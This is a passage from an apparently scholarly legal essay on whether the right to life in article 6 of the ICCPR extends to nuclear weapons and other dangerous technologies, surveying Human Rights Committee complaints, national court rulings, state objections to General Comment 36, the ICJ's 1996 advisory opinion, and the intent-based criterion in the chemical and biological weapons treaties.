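The Dutch government replied that it was not considering any use of nuclear weapons, and that the complainants' delay in coming to the Committee hardly suggested an imminent danger. The Human Rights Committee dealt with the case in one paragraph, applying the test from *E.W.* to "the State's stance on the use of nuclear weapons" and finding that nobody was a victim. It did not answer the argument about imminence or accept the Netherlands' invitation to repeat the remark about public debate.

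*Aalbersberg* was the hardest of these complaints to win because it concerned a legal opinion about when a weapon may be used, which endangers nobody until someone acts on it. The Woensdrecht base was at least a potential target for attack.

### Objectors, conscripts and a field of maize

Other Dutch objectors complained about what the state had done to them personally. The Human Rights Committee's *E.C.W. v. The Netherlands* (1993) concerned a doctor who twice sat on the road to the Woensdrecht base in 1987. A magistrate fined him for obstructing traffic, and an appeal court upheld the convictions but imposed no penalty. He argued that he should not be convicted for protesting against a military strategy that violated article 6. The Committee repeated its remark about public debate and held that a conviction for blocking a road raises no issue under that article.

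In the Human Rights Committee's *A.R.U. v. The Netherlands* (1993), a conscript refused to report for duty because he thought serving in an army with a nuclear strategy would make him an accessory to genocide. A military court sentenced him to six months in prison. The Committee held that he could not become a victim "by mere reference to the requirement to do military service", as it had already decided in two Dutch cases in 1991. It rejected this claim under article 3 of the Optional Protocol, which covers complaints incompatible with the Covenant, rather than article 1. This decision comes closer than any other nuclear decision to putting the claim outside article 6, but the Committee excluded only the duty to serve in the army and did not discuss the weapons.

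Unlike the thousands of complainants in *E.W.*, each of these two men had suffered a specific harm. But that harm was a punishment, which did not threaten their lives. The weapons might have threatened their lives, but no more than anyone else's.

The Human Rights Committee applies the same requirement to technologies that are not weapons. In 2001, André Brun was one of about 200 people who destroyed a plot of genetically modified maize. The French agriculture minister had authorised a company, Biogemma, to grow it in an open field. After a court convicted him, Brun complained to the Committee that nobody knew the long-term risks of such crops. He relied on the precautionary principle, the rule that scientific uncertainty does not excuse delay in acting against serious or irreversible harm. In *André Brun v. France* (2006), the Committee cited *E.W.*, *Bordes* and *Aalbersberg* and found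 no actual or imminent threat to his right to life. Complaints about risky research in general will be harder to distinguish from this case than from the nuclear ones, because it concerned a private company's authorised experiment with a technology meant for peaceful use.

Brun had pointed to an older decision, *E.H.P. v. Canada* (1982), in which the Committee sounded more receptive. The Committee observed that the complaint, which concerned radioactive waste, raised serious issues about the duty to protect human life, but found it inadmissible because the complainant had not first used the remedies available in Canada. The Committee probably sounded more receptive because the waste was already there, close to people's homes.

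### What national courts did

The Optional Protocol's victim requirement does not bind national judges, who could have gone further than the Committee. About 20,000 people, including those who later complained in *E.W.*, sued over the Woensdrecht missiles through a foundation whose name means "Ban the Cruise Missiles". The Dutch courts at first considered only whether they could hear the case. As the Human Rights Committee recounts, the District Court of The Hague held in 1986 that it had no jurisdiction. The Court of Appeal held in 1987 that checking treaties against the state's other obligations was a job for Parliament.

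In 1989 the Dutch Supreme Court called that reasoning mistaken and examined the arguments itself. It concluded that neither deploying the missiles nor using them as the treaty with the United States envisaged would violate international law. The published case report, *Stichting Verbiedt de Kruisraketten (SVK) and Others* (1997), lists among the issues article 6 of the Covenant and the relevance of a greater risk of nuclear accident or war. This ruling damaged the campaigners' case more than anything the Committee wrote, because the court rejected their arguments on the merits.

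The second round of Dutch litigation, which led to *Aalbersberg*, ended differently. In 1995 a district court appointed three experts to advise on questions such as whether civilians could rely directly on the law of war. The appeal court then required a realistic and specific threat that the Dutch state would use nuclear weapons, and found none. In 2001 the Supreme Court agreed that there was no such threat, and added that decisions on foreign policy and defence belonged to the political authorities, not a civil court.

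In July 1983, the Canadian cabinet decided to let the United States test cruise missiles in Canada. Operation Dismantle, a disarmament group, sued under section 7 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which protects life, liberty and security of the person. As Young explains in *Operation Dismantle v. The Queen* (2010), the group argued that the tests made nuclear war, and an attack on Canada, more likely. The dispute was over whether this could be proved. The trial judge let the claim proceed, but the Federal Court of Appeal stopped it, and the Supreme Court of Canada dismissed the group's appeal in 1985.

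Five of the six judges held that the claim could not be proved. Chief Justice Dickson wrote that the link between the government's decision and any violation of Canadians' rights was "too uncertain, speculative and hypothetical to sustain a cause of action". The tests might help to cause a war, but they might equally deter one. Double Aspect's *Operation Dismantle at the Olympics* (2012), a Canadian law blog's post on an English challenge to the missiles that guarded the London Olympics, tentatively suggests that it is better for courts to admit that such claims cannot be proved than to pretend to weigh the evidence. The best expert on whether missiles are safe and necessary is usually a senior officer on the government's side, and the claimants have little chance of contradicting him.

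Justice Wilson also dismissed the appeal, but her reason matters much more here. She thought that the group might be able to prove its case and that the court should not prejudge the question. But she held that the tests would not violate section 7 even if they did increase the danger to Canadians' lives. According to Young, she reasoned that governments constantly raise and lower the risks to their citizens, and that protecting the whole community may require steps that endanger some or all of its members. For example, a government that declares war to preserve the nation's liberty exposes its citizens to death without breaching their right to life. She therefore applied a strong presumption that section 7 was not meant to cover acts that concern relations with other states and do not target anyone at home.

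None of the six judges accepted the government's argument that defence decisions are beyond judicial review. Wilson thought the courts should not give up reviewing such decisions just because the matter is weighty. Canadian lawyers still cite the case for this point. *Canadian cases in public international law in 2023*, a survey of recent judgments, relies on it to criticise a judge who treated the question of genocide as one for politicians.

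The German Constitutional Court considered who was responsible for the danger. In the Federal Constitutional Court's *Pershing II and Cruise Missile ... Decision I* (1983), it held that a person may complain about the effects of an official act only if a German authority could be answerable for those effects under the constitution's basic rights. The complainants feared a Soviet strike on the American missiles, and the decision to launch one would have been Moscow's. (The Federal Constitutional Court's *Headnotes to the Judgment of the Second Senate of 18 December 1984* (1984) cover a separate case about the same missiles, in which the Greens relied on the powers of parliament and not on the right to life.)

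In October 1987, the court took a different approach to complaints about stored chemical weapons. People who lived near American depots in West Germany complained that their government was failing to protect them. The court accepted that the constitutional right to life and physical integrity obliges the state to protect people from such dangers. But it gave the authorities wide discretion over how to do so, and said they would breach the duty only if they did nothing or took plainly inadequate measures. The stored weapons therefore engaged the right to life, but the complaints failed because the court found no breach.

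The two German rulings are easier to reconcile than they look. The courts were more willing to recognise a duty when the danger came from the weapon itself than when it depended on someone else's decision. Chemical shells can leak in storage, whereas Pershing missiles endangered people nearby mainly because a foreign government might decide to attack the missiles.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (2018) refused to hear a complaint about American nuclear weapons at the Büchel air base. It found that the complainant had not sufficiently shown a violation of basic rights, including the right to life, and could not rely on rules of international law addressed only to states.

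### What a failed complaint settles

The table groups the rulings by reason. Some appear more than once, because the judges gave several reasons or disagreed among themselves.

| Reason for failure | Cases | Does it deny that the right is engaged? |
|---|---|---|
| No personal victim, or no imminent violation | *E.W.*; *Bordes*; *Aalbersberg*; *A.R.U.*; *Brun*; Dutch Supreme Court, 2001 | Not directly. It denies these people a remedy |
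| Causation too speculative, or science too uncertain | *Operation Dismantle* (majority); *Bordes*, on the risk of an accident | No. It denies that a court can establish the danger |
| Unsuitable for courts or for the complaints procedure | *E.C.W.*; remark in *E.W.*; Dutch Supreme Court, 2001 | No |
| Another state would cause the harm | German Pershing decision, 1983 | Only as against this state |
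| The right does not extend to this kind of act | Justice Wilson in *Operation Dismantle*; France's argument in *Bordes*, left undecided | Yes |
| No breach on the merits | Dutch Supreme Court, 1989; German chemical weapons decision, 1987 | No. The German court accepted a duty to protect |

Justice Wilson is the only judge in the table who squarely held that the right did not cover the government's act, but her opinion is of limited use elsewhere for two reasons. First, it concerns foreign relations, where a government accepts one danger to counter another. A ministry that lets a company run a hazardous laboratory for profit could not easily claim to be doing that. Second, she was interpreting section 7, which, unlike article 6, does not say that the law must protect life.

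The Committee's decisions do not settle how far article 6 extends. The victim requirement comes from the Optional Protocol and determines who may complain. The duties in article 6 come from the Covenant, which binds even states that never joined the Protocol. A state therefore keeps those duties even when a complaint fails because the complainant was not a victim. The Committee seems to have taken this view in *Bordes*, where it repeated that testing nuclear weapons threatens the right to life. Repeating this would have been very odd if it had just decided that the right did not apply to testing.

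But the victim test is partly substantive. The complainants' lawyer in *E.W.* asked the Committee to leave the question to the merits, rightly arguing that deciding who was a victim meant deciding what article 6 covers. If article 6 protected people against every increase in the risk of nuclear attack, everyone living near Woensdrecht would have been a victim from the day the building work began. The Committee found that nobody was, so it must have thought that a remote risk of this kind does not, by itself, interfere with anyone's right to life. A government may fairly cite *E.W.* for that point.

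The Human Rights Committee's decisions on these complaints do not establish that preparation is exempt from the right to life. Under General Comment 36, states must deal with reasonably foreseeable threats, and a threat can be foreseeable for decades before it is imminent. Most preparatory development happens during that period, when the state may already have a duty to act but no individual can yet bring a complaint. The Committee decided all of these complaints before it adopted General Comment 36 in 2018, so none of the decisions applies the newer wording.

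Complaints are only one way of holding a state to the Covenant. Reviews of a state's record do not require a victim, which helps answer critics who could object that a duty nobody can enforce is not much of a duty. Other United Nations bodies have also considered weapons without requiring a victim. While *Bordes* was pending, the draft resolution *Nuclear tests and the enjoyment of human rights* (1995) treated the French tests as a matter concerning "above all the right to life". The draft was before the UN Sub-Commission on Prevention of Discrimination and Protection of Minorities, a panel of experts.

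Campaigners now use these reviews to make the arguments that failed in complaints. Several civil-society groups submitted *The Netherland's nuclear weapons policies and human rights law* for a 2022 review of the Netherlands. It argues that the country violates the right to life, as General Comment 36 interprets it, by hosting about 20 American nuclear bombs at Volkel air base and preparing Dutch pilots to drop them. The claim about hosting is weak because hosting is not on the General Comment's list of forbidden acts, most of that list depends on a state's other obligations, and the Netherlands has not joined the 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons. The argument about NATO's declared readiness to use the bombs is stronger, because that readiness could count as a "threat", which the General Comment condemns without qualification. Nobody would have to prove that a particular Dutch citizen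 was in imminent danger, but the reviewers would first have to decide whether nuclear deterrence is legally a threat.

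## Why do some states and scholars reject these statements?

Four nuclear-armed states objected in writing to the 2017 draft of the paragraph on weapons of mass destruction, each for a different reason. *Threat and use of nuclear weapons contrary to right to life*, a pair of commentaries by Rietiker and Ware, members of anti-nuclear lawyers' groups, quotes or summarises all four objections. Ware chose the passages and disagrees with all four governments on the subject, so he may not have picked their best arguments, but the passages are full enough to show how the objections differ.

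### What governments told the Committee

The United States wrote that the states parties had never empowered the Human Rights Committee "to fashion or otherwise determine their treaty obligations", and that some of the Committee's more ambitious opinions looked like attempts to fill gaps in the Covenant. It argued that states should fill any gaps by amending the treaty, with each state deciding for itself whether to accept the new obligations.

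Russia argued that regulating weapons was outside the Committee's competence. Specific treaties govern weapons of mass destruction, each with its own "circle of participants", and Russia thought it unlawful to extend the duties in those treaties automatically to every party to the Covenant.

The British government did not dispute that the Committee could write general comments, but it refused to accept that the threat or use of nuclear weapons is incompatible with the right to life. It did agree that their "indiscriminate use" is incompatible with that right. It would pay reparation for nuclear testing or use only where it was legally liable and the claimants had proved causation and loss. France argued that the law of armed conflict defines and limits the right to life during war and does not categorically prohibit threatening or using nuclear weapons.

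Only Russia's argument, if correct, would mean that nuclear weapons do not engage the right to life at all. Britain's concession about indiscriminate use implies that article 6 applies to nuclear weapons, leaving only the question of which uses breach it. France also assumes that the right applies in war, but holds that another body of law determines its content. The American argument is about who may interpret article 6, so a government could accept it in full and still conclude that the article covers nuclear weapons.

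Brazil supported the draft. It cited Antônio Augusto Cançado Trindade, a judge of the International Court of Justice, who had argued that the lingering effects of nuclear weapons violate the right to life of people not yet born as well as those now living. Brazil added that security doctrines based on "the threat of ending life on earth" have no place in a rules-based international order.

Governments also objected to the draft's two closing paragraphs, on war itself. As the UN Human Rights Committee recorded in October 2018, Canada wanted both deleted because it did not think the Committee should deal with peace and security. The United States said the resort to force was a matter for the Security Council. Britain called one paragraph aspirational and unhelpful and thought the other exceeded the Committee's mandate. France was willing to let the Committee discuss the subject but complained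 that the text left out self-defence. The Committee kept both paragraphs, with some changes.

Daniel Rietiker, writing in the collection by Clark and colleagues, reports that some commentators and certain states, France in particular, had already accused the UN Human Rights Committee of overstepping its mandate with its 1984 comment on nuclear weapons. The comment's demand that states recognise the weapons as crimes against humanity echoed a 1961 General Assembly resolution, which passed by 55 votes to 20, with 26 abstentions. In 2016 the Committee's own chair, Fabián Salvioli, told the Committee that the paragraph containing this demand "left much to be desired", because a comment on article 6 should concentrate on how a subject specifically affects the right to life.

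### Can the Committee create obligations?

Ware replies to the United States that article 40(4) of the Covenant expressly allows the Committee to issue general comments, and that the Committee has done so for decades. This is true but answers only part of the objection, because the United States complained that the article does not oblige states to follow the comments.

A better reply comes from the International Court of Justice. In 2010 the Court decided a case that Guinea had brought against the Democratic Republic of the Congo over the arrest and expulsion of a Guinean businessman, Ahmadou Sadio Diallo. It had to interpret the Covenant's rule on expelling foreigners, and it referred to both the Committee's decisions on complaints and its general comments. The Court said that it was not obliged to adopt the Committee's interpretation but should give it "great weight", because states had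 set up this independent body specifically to supervise the treaty. (Roger Clark, discussing the American objection, found only one occasion on which the Court had mentioned a general comment, an advisory opinion of 2012. He overlooked *Diallo*, which helps his side more.)

An expert body's view can carry great weight without being decisive. In 2021, in a case between Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, the same Court considered the view of the United Nations committee on racial discrimination that differences of treatment based on nationality could count as racial discrimination, but interpreted the treaty differently. A state that disagrees with an expert body may therefore turn out to be right.

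The International Law Commission reached a similar middle position in 2018. If a treaty's parties agree on its meaning, in words or through their practice, that agreement counts in interpreting it. The Commission concluded that an expert body's statement can give rise to such an agreement or refer to one, but that a state's silence should not be presumed to mean acceptance. It added that these conclusions did not reduce whatever the statements themselves contribute to interpretation. On this approach, nobody can claim that all the Covenant's parties have accepted the paragraph on weapons of mass destruction, since several objected to it in writing.

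Scholars disagree about how much weight general comments deserve. Clark quotes a survey by Kerstin Mechlem, a specialist in human-rights law, who found that some commentators attach no legal value to them, others consider them useful guidance, and many give them considerable weight. Mechlem advised the committees to follow the ordinary rules of treaty interpretation more carefully because their comments matter. Rietiker goes further and calls general comments "authentic" interpretations. That word is unfortunate, because international lawyers normally reserve it for interpretations agreed on by the treaty's parties.

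Peter Weiss, another contributor to the collection, goes further. He argues that leading scholars can create international law as well as interpret it, because the Court's Statute lists their writings among the materials that the Court applies. But under the Statute, those writings are only a "subsidiary means" of finding out what the law is. Arguments like this are likely to confirm the American government's suspicion that campaigners are making law without the consent of states.

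A general comment is best read as a weighty argument about what a treaty means, which a state can answer with a better one. Telling the Committee to wait for an amendment is not an adequate answer, because someone has to decide what "arbitrarily" and "protected by law" mean in the treaty as it stands. The United States does not treat the comments as worthless. In its observations on an earlier draft comment, about the right to liberty, it thanked the Committee for its "significant contributions" (United States, 2014), and Clark reports that the US submission on the right to life ran to twenty single-spaced pages.

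The objection is most persuasive where the Committee goes beyond its earlier decisions, as it does on the development of new weapons. According to the UN Human Rights Committee's *Summary record of the 3481st meeting* (2018), the Committee's own members were uneasy about this. Olivier de Frouville urged caution on a subject in which the Committee had no experience. Yadh Ben Achour complained that the Committee was inconsistent, sometimes claiming the right to make new rules without earlier decisions to support them and at other times refusing to do so for fear of acting like a legislature.

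Some submissions had called for the Committee to delete the whole sentence restricting autonomous weapons, and others for it to remove only the reference to developing them. Yuval Shany, the rapporteur, agreed that it would be "more prudent" to deal with how states use such systems than with how they develop them. Ahmed Fathalla and Christof Heyns wanted to keep the reference to development, and they prevailed. But when Sarah Cleveland proposed that states "must" not put these weapons into operation before establishing that their use is lawful, Shany replied that "must" would require the Committee to drop the reference to development. The Committee was able to keep it partly because it used the weaker verb "should".

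The same record bears on whether the restriction forbids developing an autonomous weapon or only developing one and then fielding it. At the end of the meeting, Shany read out that such systems should not be "developed or put into operation", which would have covered development alone. The published text has "and" instead of "or". Members may have narrowed the restriction on purpose, or may not have noticed that the change affected its meaning. Either way, a state that wants to contest the Committee's authority over weapons research has much stronger grounds in this wording than in the condemnation of nuclear use.

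### Does the law of war take over?

France's objection relies on the principle of *lex specialis*, under which a more specific body of law guides or displaces a general one. Several other states made the same argument about new weapons, which they considered a matter for the law of armed conflict and not for the Committee. Shany answered that the Committee was concerned with weapons only because they affect the right to life. This explains the Committee's interest in weapons, but not which body of law prevails when the two conflict. Both sides look for that answer in the International Court of Justice's July 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons.

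The United Kingdom's *Letter dated 16 June 1995 from the Legal Adviser* (1995) complained to the Court that non-governmental organisations had lobbied for years for a ruling that using nuclear weapons is always unlawful. It asked the Court not to answer the question, which it considered vague and abstract. The United States also wanted the Court to decline, because whether a nuclear strike was lawful would depend on the weapon, the military need to destroy the target and the danger to civilians, and the judges could only guess at these in advance.

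The World Health Organization (WHO) and the General Assembly each sent the Court a request. In the WHO case, the United States argued that the organisation was not competent to ask, and that nothing in the law of armed conflict prohibited nuclear weapons as such. The Court refused the WHO's request. It reasoned that the WHO could deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons, but that the legality of their use was outside its remit because those effects are the same whether or not the use is lawful.

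A critic of the Human Rights Committee could cite that ruling to argue that the Committee, too, is a specialised body that has strayed into arms control. But the comparison fails on one point. The WHO can improve health without deciding whether an attack is legal, whereas supervising article 6 requires the Committee to decide which deprivations of life are arbitrary.

The Court did answer the General Assembly. Some states had argued that the Covenant was meant for peacetime and does not mention weapons. The judges replied that its protection "does not cease in times of war", except for rights that states may suspend in an emergency, and the right to life is not one of them. They also held that, in hostilities, the law of armed conflict determines whether a killing is arbitrary. A soldier who shoots an enemy soldier in battle has normally not killed arbitrarily, although the same shot in peacetime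 might be murder. Whether a death from a particular weapon in war violates article 6 therefore depends on the law of war and not on the Covenant's words alone.

Applying that law, the Court found that the threat or use of nuclear weapons would "generally" be unlawful. It could not decide whether either would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival is at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this conclusion, and the president's casting vote decided it. The Court also declined to rule on the policy of deterrence.

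The opinion concerns threat and use because the General Assembly's question used those words. Weiss, who took part in the campaign, recalls that it was difficult to get even "threat" included. The judges looked at treaties on making, testing, possessing and deploying nuclear weapons, but only to see whether these implied a ban on using them. They decided the treaties might foreshadow such a ban but did not amount to one. The opinion does not settle whether a state may develop a nuclear weapon, so neither the Committee's critics nor its supporters can cite it as authority on that question.

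France is therefore right about much of what happens in a war. If the law of armed conflict permits a particular nuclear strike, the Court's reasoning makes it hard to call the resulting deaths arbitrary. The Committee's statement that nuclear use is incompatible with the right to life goes further than the Court did, because it makes no exception for a state fighting for its survival. Ariana Smith, another contributor to the collection by Clark and colleagues, thinks the exception could never apply, because radiation cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. But the Court had considered the same arguments about distinction and did not think they settled the extreme case.

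The Court's rule covers killing in hostilities, and so only the ban on arbitrary deprivation of life. Designing a warhead in peacetime does not itself kill anyone, so any claim about such preparatory work rests on the duty to protect life by law, on which the Court did not rule. The law of armed conflict also has few rules for peacetime, apart from the duty to review whether a new weapon would be lawful. If the American government was right that this law does not prohibit nuclear weapons as such, the same law can hardly be the specific law that governs their development.

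The Committee's view is that the two bodies of law apply together. Shany told the members in October 2018 that a practice that violates the principles of precaution and proportionality in war is also an arbitrary deprivation of life, but that complying with the law of war does not always guarantee compliance with human-rights law. He defended the paragraphs on war by relying on article 31(3)(c) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under which an interpreter takes account of other rules that bind the parties. He accepted that the law on the resort to force was more specific there and described the Covenant's role as complementary. Even the United States had proposed that the general comment name armed conflict as an example of an emergency in which the fundamental guarantees of article 6 continue to apply.

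Rietiker gives an example of a human-rights court judging a choice of weapon. In October 1999 Russian aircraft bombed Urus-Martan, a town held by rebels in Chechnya, destroying 13 houses. The European Court of Human Rights was prepared to accept that Russia had no alternative to air strikes, but still found a violation of the right to life because the air force had dropped high-explosive fragmentation bombs of 250 to 270 kilograms on an inhabited area. The judges called such bombs indiscriminate and their use there "manifestly disproportionate". The case shows that human-rights judges can assess weapons without leaving the whole question to military lawyers. It does not refute France's reading of article 6, because the judges were applying the European Convention, whose wording on lethal force is stricter than the Covenant's.

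### Five recognised nuclear powers

Even if the law of war barely covers building a bomb, a state may argue that weapons treaties are the more specific law. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states because each had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Every other member promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons. The argument is that it would be strange if those five were violating the right to life by having weapons the treaty assumes they have.

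This objection has some force against any claim that possession is already illegal for everyone. Clark, who supports the general comment, concedes that its requirement to destroy existing stockpiles goes beyond what the nuclear powers have accepted. Russia also got most of what it wanted in the Committee's phrase "in accordance with their international obligations". On the more plausible reading, this phrase makes the duty to refrain from developing and stockpiling these weapons depend on which treaties a state has joined.

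But the treaty gives the five nuclear-weapon states less than they sometimes suggest. It recognises their status without granting a permanent right to it, and article VI obliges them to negotiate towards disarmament. In 1996 the International Court's judges agreed unanimously that states must conclude those negotiations as well as begin them. The Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested nuclear weapons, later sued to enforce this duty, but in 2016 the Court dismissed the cases on procedural grounds by very narrow majorities. Clark, who served on the islands' legal team, called the case law the Court relied on "frankly incoherent".

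Four other nuclear-armed states also cannot rely on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined it, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. All four are parties to the Covenant. China, by contrast, is a recognised nuclear power under the treaty but has signed the Covenant without ratifying it, as the Arms Control Association notes. For every member except the five recognised nuclear powers, the treaty supports the Committee's position, because it already forbids them to manufacture nuclear weapons.

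Supporters of the general comment counter the older treaty with a newer one, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. A United Nations conference adopted it in July 2017 by 122 votes to one, with the Netherlands against and Singapore abstaining. It entered into force in January 2021, and by late 2025 more than seventy states were parties. The same prohibitions apply to every member. Members promise never to develop, test, produce, acquire, possess, stockpile, transfer, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or let another state station them on their territory. The preamble refers to human-rights law, and article 6 requires each member to help people under its jurisdiction who have been harmed by the use or testing of nuclear weapons.

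Even so, none of the treaty's prohibitions mentions research. The earliest stage they cover is developing a weapon, and the preamble expressly preserves members' right to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes.

None of the nine nuclear-armed states or the members of the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) has joined the treaty. A treaty binds only its parties, so its effect on other states depends on whether its rules have become customary law. On the day the treaty was adopted, the United States, Britain and France declared that they would never join and would not accept any claim that it contributed to customary law. Rietiker thinks that parts of the treaty, especially the ban on testing, already reflect customary law. He may be right about testing, which nearly every state has given up. The claim is much weaker for possession, because the International Court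 of Justice looks for a settled practice that includes the states whose interests a rule specially affects, and the nuclear-armed states are keeping their weapons.

Rietiker and Ware record that the Committee rejected a proposal from the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom to require the Covenant's parties to support the 2017 treaty. Ware interprets this as respect for each state's freedom to decide whether to join treaties. The rejection also undermines his description of the general comment as a comprehensive legal condemnation of producing and possessing nuclear weapons, since the Committee condemned their threat and use but left possession largely to the treaties.

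### Does deterrence save lives?

Defenders of nuclear weapons use the right to life to argue against the Committee. They argue that if the weapons prevent wars, they protect far more people than they endanger, and a state that gave them up might be failing in its duty to protect its population. The three Western nuclear powers made a similar argument in their 2017 declaration, crediting deterrence with keeping the peace in Europe and North Asia for more than seventy years.

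In his dissent from the 1996 opinion, Judge Stephen Schwebel asked whether anyone could seriously call an American threat against Iraq unlawful. In January 1991, shortly before the Gulf War, Secretary of State James Baker warned Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, of vengeance if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons. Iraq did not use them, and Aziz later told a United Nations official that his government had taken the warning as a nuclear threat.

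Under the Committee's wording, the nuclear threat against Iraq was incompatible with the right to life, which is an uncomfortable result if the threat saved thousands of people from nerve gas. Iraq's leaders may have had other reasons not to use the gas, so the example is less decisive than it looks, but it would be foolish to assume that nuclear threats never save lives.

Whether deterrence saves lives overall depends on numbers that nobody has. If nuclear weapons reduce the chance of a conventional world war that would kill 50 million people by ten percentage points over a century, they save 5 million lives on average. If they also add a one per cent chance of a nuclear war that would kill a billion people, they kill 10 million people on average, and deterrence does more harm than good. If the added chance is only half of one per cent, the two effects cancel out. These figures are invented,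 and small changes in them reverse the answer. Decades without a nuclear war cannot show whether deterrence saves lives overall, because a long peace would also be likely if the yearly risk were small but real.

Some opponents of deterrence reject this calculation, arguing that a right to life would mean little if a government could sacrifice innocent people whenever doing so would save more lives. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court took a similar view in 2006, when it struck down a law that allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner with passengers on board to save people on the ground. The comparison applies fully to launching a nuclear weapon at a city, but less well to possessing one, because deterrence is meant to prevent anyone from being killed.

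Smith argues instead from the law of self-defence, which limits force to what is needed to stop or repel the attack. She contends that a nuclear strike would always exceed that limit, so threatening one is always unlawful. She is probably right in most cases where the strike would answer a conventional attack. Her argument is harder to sustain where it would answer a nuclear attack, and the International Court left open whether such a strike could be lawful.

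Weiss suggests borrowing from New York criminal law, under which a person commits the offence of menacing by displaying a deadly weapon to put someone in reasonable fear of injury or death. He thinks this perfectly describes the head of a nuclear-armed state. But because the offence requires a display, it might cover a state that parades its missiles but would not cover one with a secret design programme. Smith believes that developing nuclear arsenals can lay the foundation for an unlawful threat, but she accepts that it "alone is not unlawful per se".

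Ben Achour saw the same conflict during the drafting of the paragraph on new weapons. He told the Committee that the rules on warfare allow states to improve their defences for war or as a deterrent, and so to develop more advanced weapons, while human-rights law urges them to limit that development. He called this a contradiction that the Committee had to face, but the general comment does not resolve it. The best available answer is that deterrence bears on whether a state has breached the right to life, not on whether the right applies. A government that says its weapons save more lives than they endanger is offering a justification for creating a danger to life, which it would not need if the right were irrelevant. Justice Wilson is the notable exception, because she thought in the Canadian cruise missile case that such decisions fell outside the right from the start.

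### Objections that reach beyond weapons

Some of these objections would not apply to a claim about a dangerous technology that is not a weapon, but others would be stronger. No treaty gives certain states a recognised position in virus research, for example, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does for five states with nuclear weapons. The law of armed conflict does not govern a civilian laboratory. A government could still argue that the right to life adds nothing to another specialised body of law, such as an environmental treaty. Where no such treaty exists, the government could not make that argument, but there would also be one less source of detailed rules about what the state must do.

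The American complaint about the Committee's authority applies to every subject. States raised it about the paragraph on the environment. According to UN Geneva, some accused the Committee of using human-rights law to add new obligations to environmental law. In the same debate, a number of states objected to the precautionary approach. The UN Human Rights Committee's *Summary record of the 3547th meeting* (2018) reports that de Frouville considered the approach a cornerstone of international law and wanted the text to say that states should "implement" it. Shany considered it controversial and preferred that they "pay due regard" to it, and his wording went into the text.

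This objection would be harder to answer for a new technology than it was for nuclear weapons, which the Committee has covered in a specific paragraph since 1984. Anyone claiming that the right to life applies to a technology the Committee has never mentioned would have to infer this from the general duty to guard against reasonably foreseeable threats, and a hostile government could call the inference an invention. The general duty itself is easier to defend, because the Committee has applied it in decisions on individual complaints as well as stating it in a comment.

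As with deterrence, a government that funds risky civilian research on viruses will argue that the work protects life, in this case because it may produce vaccines. It may add that rivals will do the work anyway, with fewer precautions. These arguments could justify taking a risk if the facts support them, but the risk still falls within the scope of the right to life. It is fair to ask a government that relies on expected benefits what it has done to reduce the danger.

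Causation is a further difficulty, as the Committee has already acknowledged. The draft paragraphs on war linked the right to life to a state's failure to settle its disputes peacefully. Ben Achour objected that such a general obligation did not necessarily affect the duty to protect life. Shany admitted that it would be very hard to trace a particular death to such a failure, and for that reason the Committee wrote only that states that fail in this way "might fall short" of their duty. It can be just as hard to trace deaths to a research project carried out many years earlier.

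Finally, the American argument of 1995 about guesswork would apply more strongly to an unfamiliar technology than it did to nuclear weapons. The International Court gave an answer despite that argument, but said it lacked the facts to decide the extreme case. The judges at least knew what a nuclear explosion does to a city, whereas a body asked about an unfinished technology would have to judge its effects without that kind of knowledge.

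## How can a weapon be told apart from a general-purpose system?

A nuclear warhead is made to explode, so the Human Rights Committee never had to decide whether it was a weapon. Most dangerous technologies are harder to classify. A centrifuge can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb. A flu virus altered in a laboratory can lead to a vaccine or an epidemic, and an AI model that finds flaws in a bank's software can help the bank fix them or help a thief exploit them.

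Arguments about dangerous technologies often confuse whether something is a weapon or a general-purpose system with how far its development has gone. A general-purpose system has many uses, only some of them harmful. A sketch of a nerve-gas shell is weapons work at a very early stage, while a chlorine plant in full production is a finished general-purpose system.

### What the maker intends

The treaties on biological and chemical weapons rely mainly on intention. *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page from the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), quotes article I of the 1972 treaty, in which states promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological agents or toxins unless "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes" can justify both the type and the quantity. A vaccine laboratory may therefore grow anthrax bacteria, but an army may not grow them to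 fill bombs.

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 works similarly. A toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons and riot control by police. Waterworks use chlorine to disinfect drinking water, but a cylinder of it becomes a chemical weapon once a soldier plans to release the gas on a village.

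Lawyers call this rule the general-purpose criterion. It is general in the sense that it covers every agent, including those nobody has invented yet, and it has no special connection with general-purpose systems. For instance, attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in 2018. The convention's lists of chemicals did not include Novichok agents until 2020, but making one to kill people was already illegal.

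The criterion's weakness is that inspectors cannot see intention. The Soviet Union helped negotiate the biological treaty, yet for years afterwards it ran a huge biological weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to do civilian medical work. The wording on types and quantities gives outsiders something they can check. Fifty tonnes of nerve agent is far more than anyone needs for medical research, and the Chemical Weapons Convention limits each state to one tonne in total of the chemicals on its strictest list. The biological treaty sets no such figures, which would be of limited use anyway because a researcher can soon grow large amounts of bacteria or viruses from one vial.

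A device can be hard to classify even when it is built for an honest purpose. In September 2001 *The New York Times* reported that the Central Intelligence Agency had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet to learn how well it would spread its contents. Officials called the work defensive, but government lawyers had disagreed about whether the Biological Weapons Convention allowed it. Their disagreement was reasonable, because the convention's exception for protective purposes appears only in the clause on biological agents. The clause on weapons and delivery equipment covers anything designed to use such agents for hostile purposes, and it has no exception for studying such devices.

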